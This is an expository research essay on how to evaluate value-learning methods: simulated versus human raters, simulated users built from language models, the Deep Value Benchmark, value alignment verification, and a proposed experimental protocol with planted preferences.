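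Their most useful result concerns the noise. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). But models trained on its ratings kept improving as they optimised the learned reward harder, while models trained on human ratings improved and then got worse. A researcher who relied on its ratings alone would have concluded that over-optimisation was not a problem, and that picking the best of 1,024 answers was much better than reinforcement learning.

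GPT-4 was too consistent. When Dubois and colleagues compared single ratings with the majority of three others from the same source, the error rate was 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for people. The 13 raters with random reversals had an error rate of 0.43, and the decline appeared when they were used. Constructed noise therefore made this simulation more realistic, but it matched only the rough amount of human inconsistency. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that it also matters which questions people get wrong, and random reversals can't reproduce that.

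This study uses human ratings as the correct answer, so it has no planted value. The ratings came from 16 people, whom the researchers selected from 34 candidates for agreeing with the researchers' own ratings more than 70% of the time. Both the human and the simulated raters preferred longer answers, so if that preference is a mistake, it affects both columns of the table.

### Giving a real person a known goal

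Researchers can study people who make real errors and still know the correct answer if they assign the goal. Knox and colleagues did this by teaching people the rewards of a driving game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did it on a larger scale in *AssistanceZero*, using Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The player sees a transparent blueprint of a house. An AI assistant doesn't see it and has to infer from the player's actions which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals to build. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes gains 1 point, and each incorrect placement or removal loses 1.

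Training such an assistant takes far more games than people can play, so Laidlaw and colleagues first needed a simulated player. They compared eight. Some simply pursued the reward, including one trained with PPO to be approximately Boltzmann-rational. Others imitated 18 recorded games by five people. A third group used the imitation as a starting point and then planned ahead. *Cross-entropy* measures how badly a simulated player predicts the moves of real ones, so lower is better:

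| Player | Cross-entropy | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitating player gave the real player's next move a typical probability of e^(−1.89), or about 15%. The Boltzmann-like player gave it about 1 in 200,000. The game has just over 20,000 possible actions, so guessing at random would have done better. The Boltzmann assumption fails immediately in this world, so the world meets the critic's standard.

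The quality of an assistant also depended on the simulated player it was trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues paired each assistant with all eight simulated players. The assistants trained with reward-seeking players did worst, and those trained with players that both imitated and planned did best. The researchers chose one assistant from the best group to test with people.

Sixteen participants each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone, with the main assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. The order of the last four varied, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had. They rated the main assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the main assistant than alone.

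The simulation had correctly predicted which of the two AI assistants would do better. In it, the main assistant reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179, while the imitating assistant reduced them only to 241. But a random guess between two assistants would be right half the time. The blueprint also removes most of the difficulty of learning values, because participants always knew exactly what they were supposed to want, even if they misplaced a block or took a slow route.

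### Language models as simulated people

A language model that simulates a person costs less than a human participant and is more flexible than a short program. Researchers have started to check how closely such models resemble the people they replace, and the results from 2026 are mostly discouraging.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. They had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. Their index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of these compare behaviour: the style of the messages, how much information the customer gives at once, requests for clarification, and reactions to the agent's mistakes. For each kind of behaviour, with a frequency of M in the model and H in people, the score is

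100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, if people complain in 20% of conversations and the model does so in 5%, the score is 40. The other two parts of the index compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it afterwards.

Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The largest difference was in style, where people scored 87 and DeepSeek 45. The simulated customers were too polite and too similar to one another. They gave all their details at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

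These experiments measured conversation rather than values, but the same faults would make a value-learning test too easy. If a simulated user states every wish clearly at the start, the method has little to infer. The test in which Claude Opus 4.6 followed a written preference profile may have this problem.

The errors also differ between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A simulator could therefore match the average participant well and still mislead researchers about how a method treats a particular group. *Measuring and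 Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judge a user simulator by the quality of the assistants trained with it. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to act like a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

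The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher scores from its training partner, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the other simulator won 58.1% of these comparisons. An automatic benchmark exaggerated that improvement, giving the same assistant a 68.4% win rate, perhaps partly because the benchmark's tasks come from the same collection of conversations as the simulator's training messages.

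This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' index, on which specialised simulators did badly. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on real chatbot messages in much the same way as the successful simulator here, yet scored only 62.0. It was a small model, and its training messages were probably very different from calls to an airline. A simulator may therefore be realistic only in the kind of conversation it was trained on. Resembling people on a list of traits may also matter less for training than being as unpredictable as they are.

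Suh and colleagues suggest an easy check to run before testing with people. They tested each assistant with simulators that were not used to train it. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the simulator based on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-playing ones. The same check should detect a value-learning method that succeeds only with the simulator its designers used.

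### Separating a value from its usual company

A test can include many new situations and still not reveal that a method has learned a surface feature instead of the value, if the two always appear together. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a value with a surface feature in the examples, then separates them in the test. A language model reads about a user who always prefers a formal AI agent that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The model must then predict whether this user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

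Nine models followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 predictions, and every model was below 50%. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference. The figure fell to 25% when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and it rose only to 33% when they were explicitly told to follow the underlying value. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The examples fit both explanations, so no method could tell from them alone whether the user cared about harm or formality. The 30% therefore measures what the models assume when the examples don't settle the question. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. The 33% is stronger evidence of a fault, because the instruction had removed the ambiguity. The models did well when the researchers told them which value each option represented, so they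 seem to have trouble working out the value from the examples.

The researchers also tested the materials on people. Participants picked the intended option in 91% of 200 trials, but they had been told which value the user preferred, so this result can't show how well people would do at the models' task.

This kind of test would have a correct answer if, in 4 of the 40 examples, the user chose an informal agent that avoids harm over a formal one that promotes justice. Avoiding harm would then explain all 40 choices and formality would explain only 36, so a method that still followed formality would fail to account for the evidence.

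### What a short test can certify

Once a robot has learned what to do, someone may want to check it without watching it in every situation. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how few questions are enough. They call a robot with policy π *ε-value aligned* if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

where V* is the best total reward that anyone could expect from that state under the human's reward function, and V^π is what the robot would get. With ε = 0, the robot behaves as well as possible by the human's standards.

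For each state, the test compares a best action with a worse one. Suppose the human's rewards are −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which is water. From some state, the best route crosses six more white squares than a shortcut that crosses one blue square. A robot with weights w for white and b for blue prefers the longer route if

6w − b > 0.

The human's weights give −6 + 50 = 44. A robot with weights of −1 and −10 gets 4 and passes, although it minds water much less than the human. One with weights of −1 and −5 gets −1 and fails, because it would take the shortcut. A robot that doesn't care about anything gets 0, so it fails too. The complete test contains one such inequality for each comparison, but many of them are redundant. In one small island world, two questions were enough, each asking which of two routes the robot prefers.

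This proof assumes that the robot acts perfectly on some reward function, that its reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the human, and that its answers are true. If the tester can ask only which action the robot would take, exact certification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time. A pass also applies only to the tested world. For example, the robot with a weight of −10 for water would misbehave in a world where the shortcut saved 20 squares. Brown and colleagues prove that a test in two specially built worlds can cover every world with the same states and rewards, but the tester must be free to design both and see everything the robot would do in them.

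They also tried a version in which the tester can't write down the human's rewards and has to build the test from the human's preferences between short drives. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%. The pilot is too small to explain the difference, but results from the simulated human alone would have made the test look nearly perfect.

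The method checks one finished robot against values that the tester already has. It would be useful at the end of an experiment with planted values, but it can't show whether a value-learning procedure found the right values.

### A protocol for a method like Armstrong's

A language model could take the robot's place in a larger version of Armstrong's sorting room. An experiment might run as follows:

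1. **Measure human errors.** Researchers teach 100 people what each object is worth in each place, in dollars, and ask each of them 200 questions in several wordings. They record how the answers miss the taught values, and in which direction. At the rate that Dubois and colleagues paid, about 30 cents per comparison, this would cost around $6,000.
2. **Plant the preferences.** One team trains a language model to have several dozen partial preferences. Most fit a single utility function, but a few contradict each other. The team also trains in the errors from the first step and a misleading surface feature, for example by delivering nearly all the valuable objects in blue crates. It then trains the model on unrelated work, so that the planted preferences are less conspicuous, and checks that the model's choices still reflect them.
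3. **Infer them.** A second team knows the rules of the room but not what the first team planted. It gets a fixed number of questions. It runs Armstrong's synthesis, this time with a real algorithm to group the different wordings, and at least four rival methods, including one that simply assumes Boltzmann errors. It commits to all its settings before it sees the answers.
4. **Change the room.** The crates change colour, and purple objects arrive. Both teams compare each method's predictions with the planted preferences that still apply.
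5. **Optimise.** A program searches 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 arrangements of the room for the one that each learned function likes best. The first team scores these arrangements by the planted utility function, to see whether their true value stops rising.
6. **Repeat with people.** The second team applies the same methods to another 100 people who have learned the same dollar values, and compares the order of the methods with their order in the third step. With five methods, the two orders would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times.

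The first step could also help with the two robots that both answer 12, 12 and 20, one because it contradicts itself and the other because it understates large gaps. If people who have learned a gap of 24 usually report about 20, researchers would have a reason to correct such answers instead of looking for a compromise. The researchers would still have to assume that people show the same bias when describing their own values as when describing values they were taught.

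The protocol lacks an independent correct answer for contradictory preferences, which is where Armstrong's method differs most from its rivals. When the preferences are consistent, the first team can compare each estimate with the utility function it planted, but no such function exists for the contradictory ones. Suppose the team planted weights of 12, 12 and 20. A method that uses only the comparisons with the floor would value the right bin at 12, one that uses only the direct comparison between the bins would value it at 10, and Armstrong's formula gives 10.46. If the team marked 10.46 as correct, it would be using Armstrong's formula to grade his own method.

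The people in the last step can't settle this either, because the researchers gave them values that were already consistent. The researchers could instead ask them about something on which they have mixed feelings of their own, point out the contradiction, and ask which compromise they would accept. Their answers would probably be the best standard available, but would depend on how the researchers asked the question.
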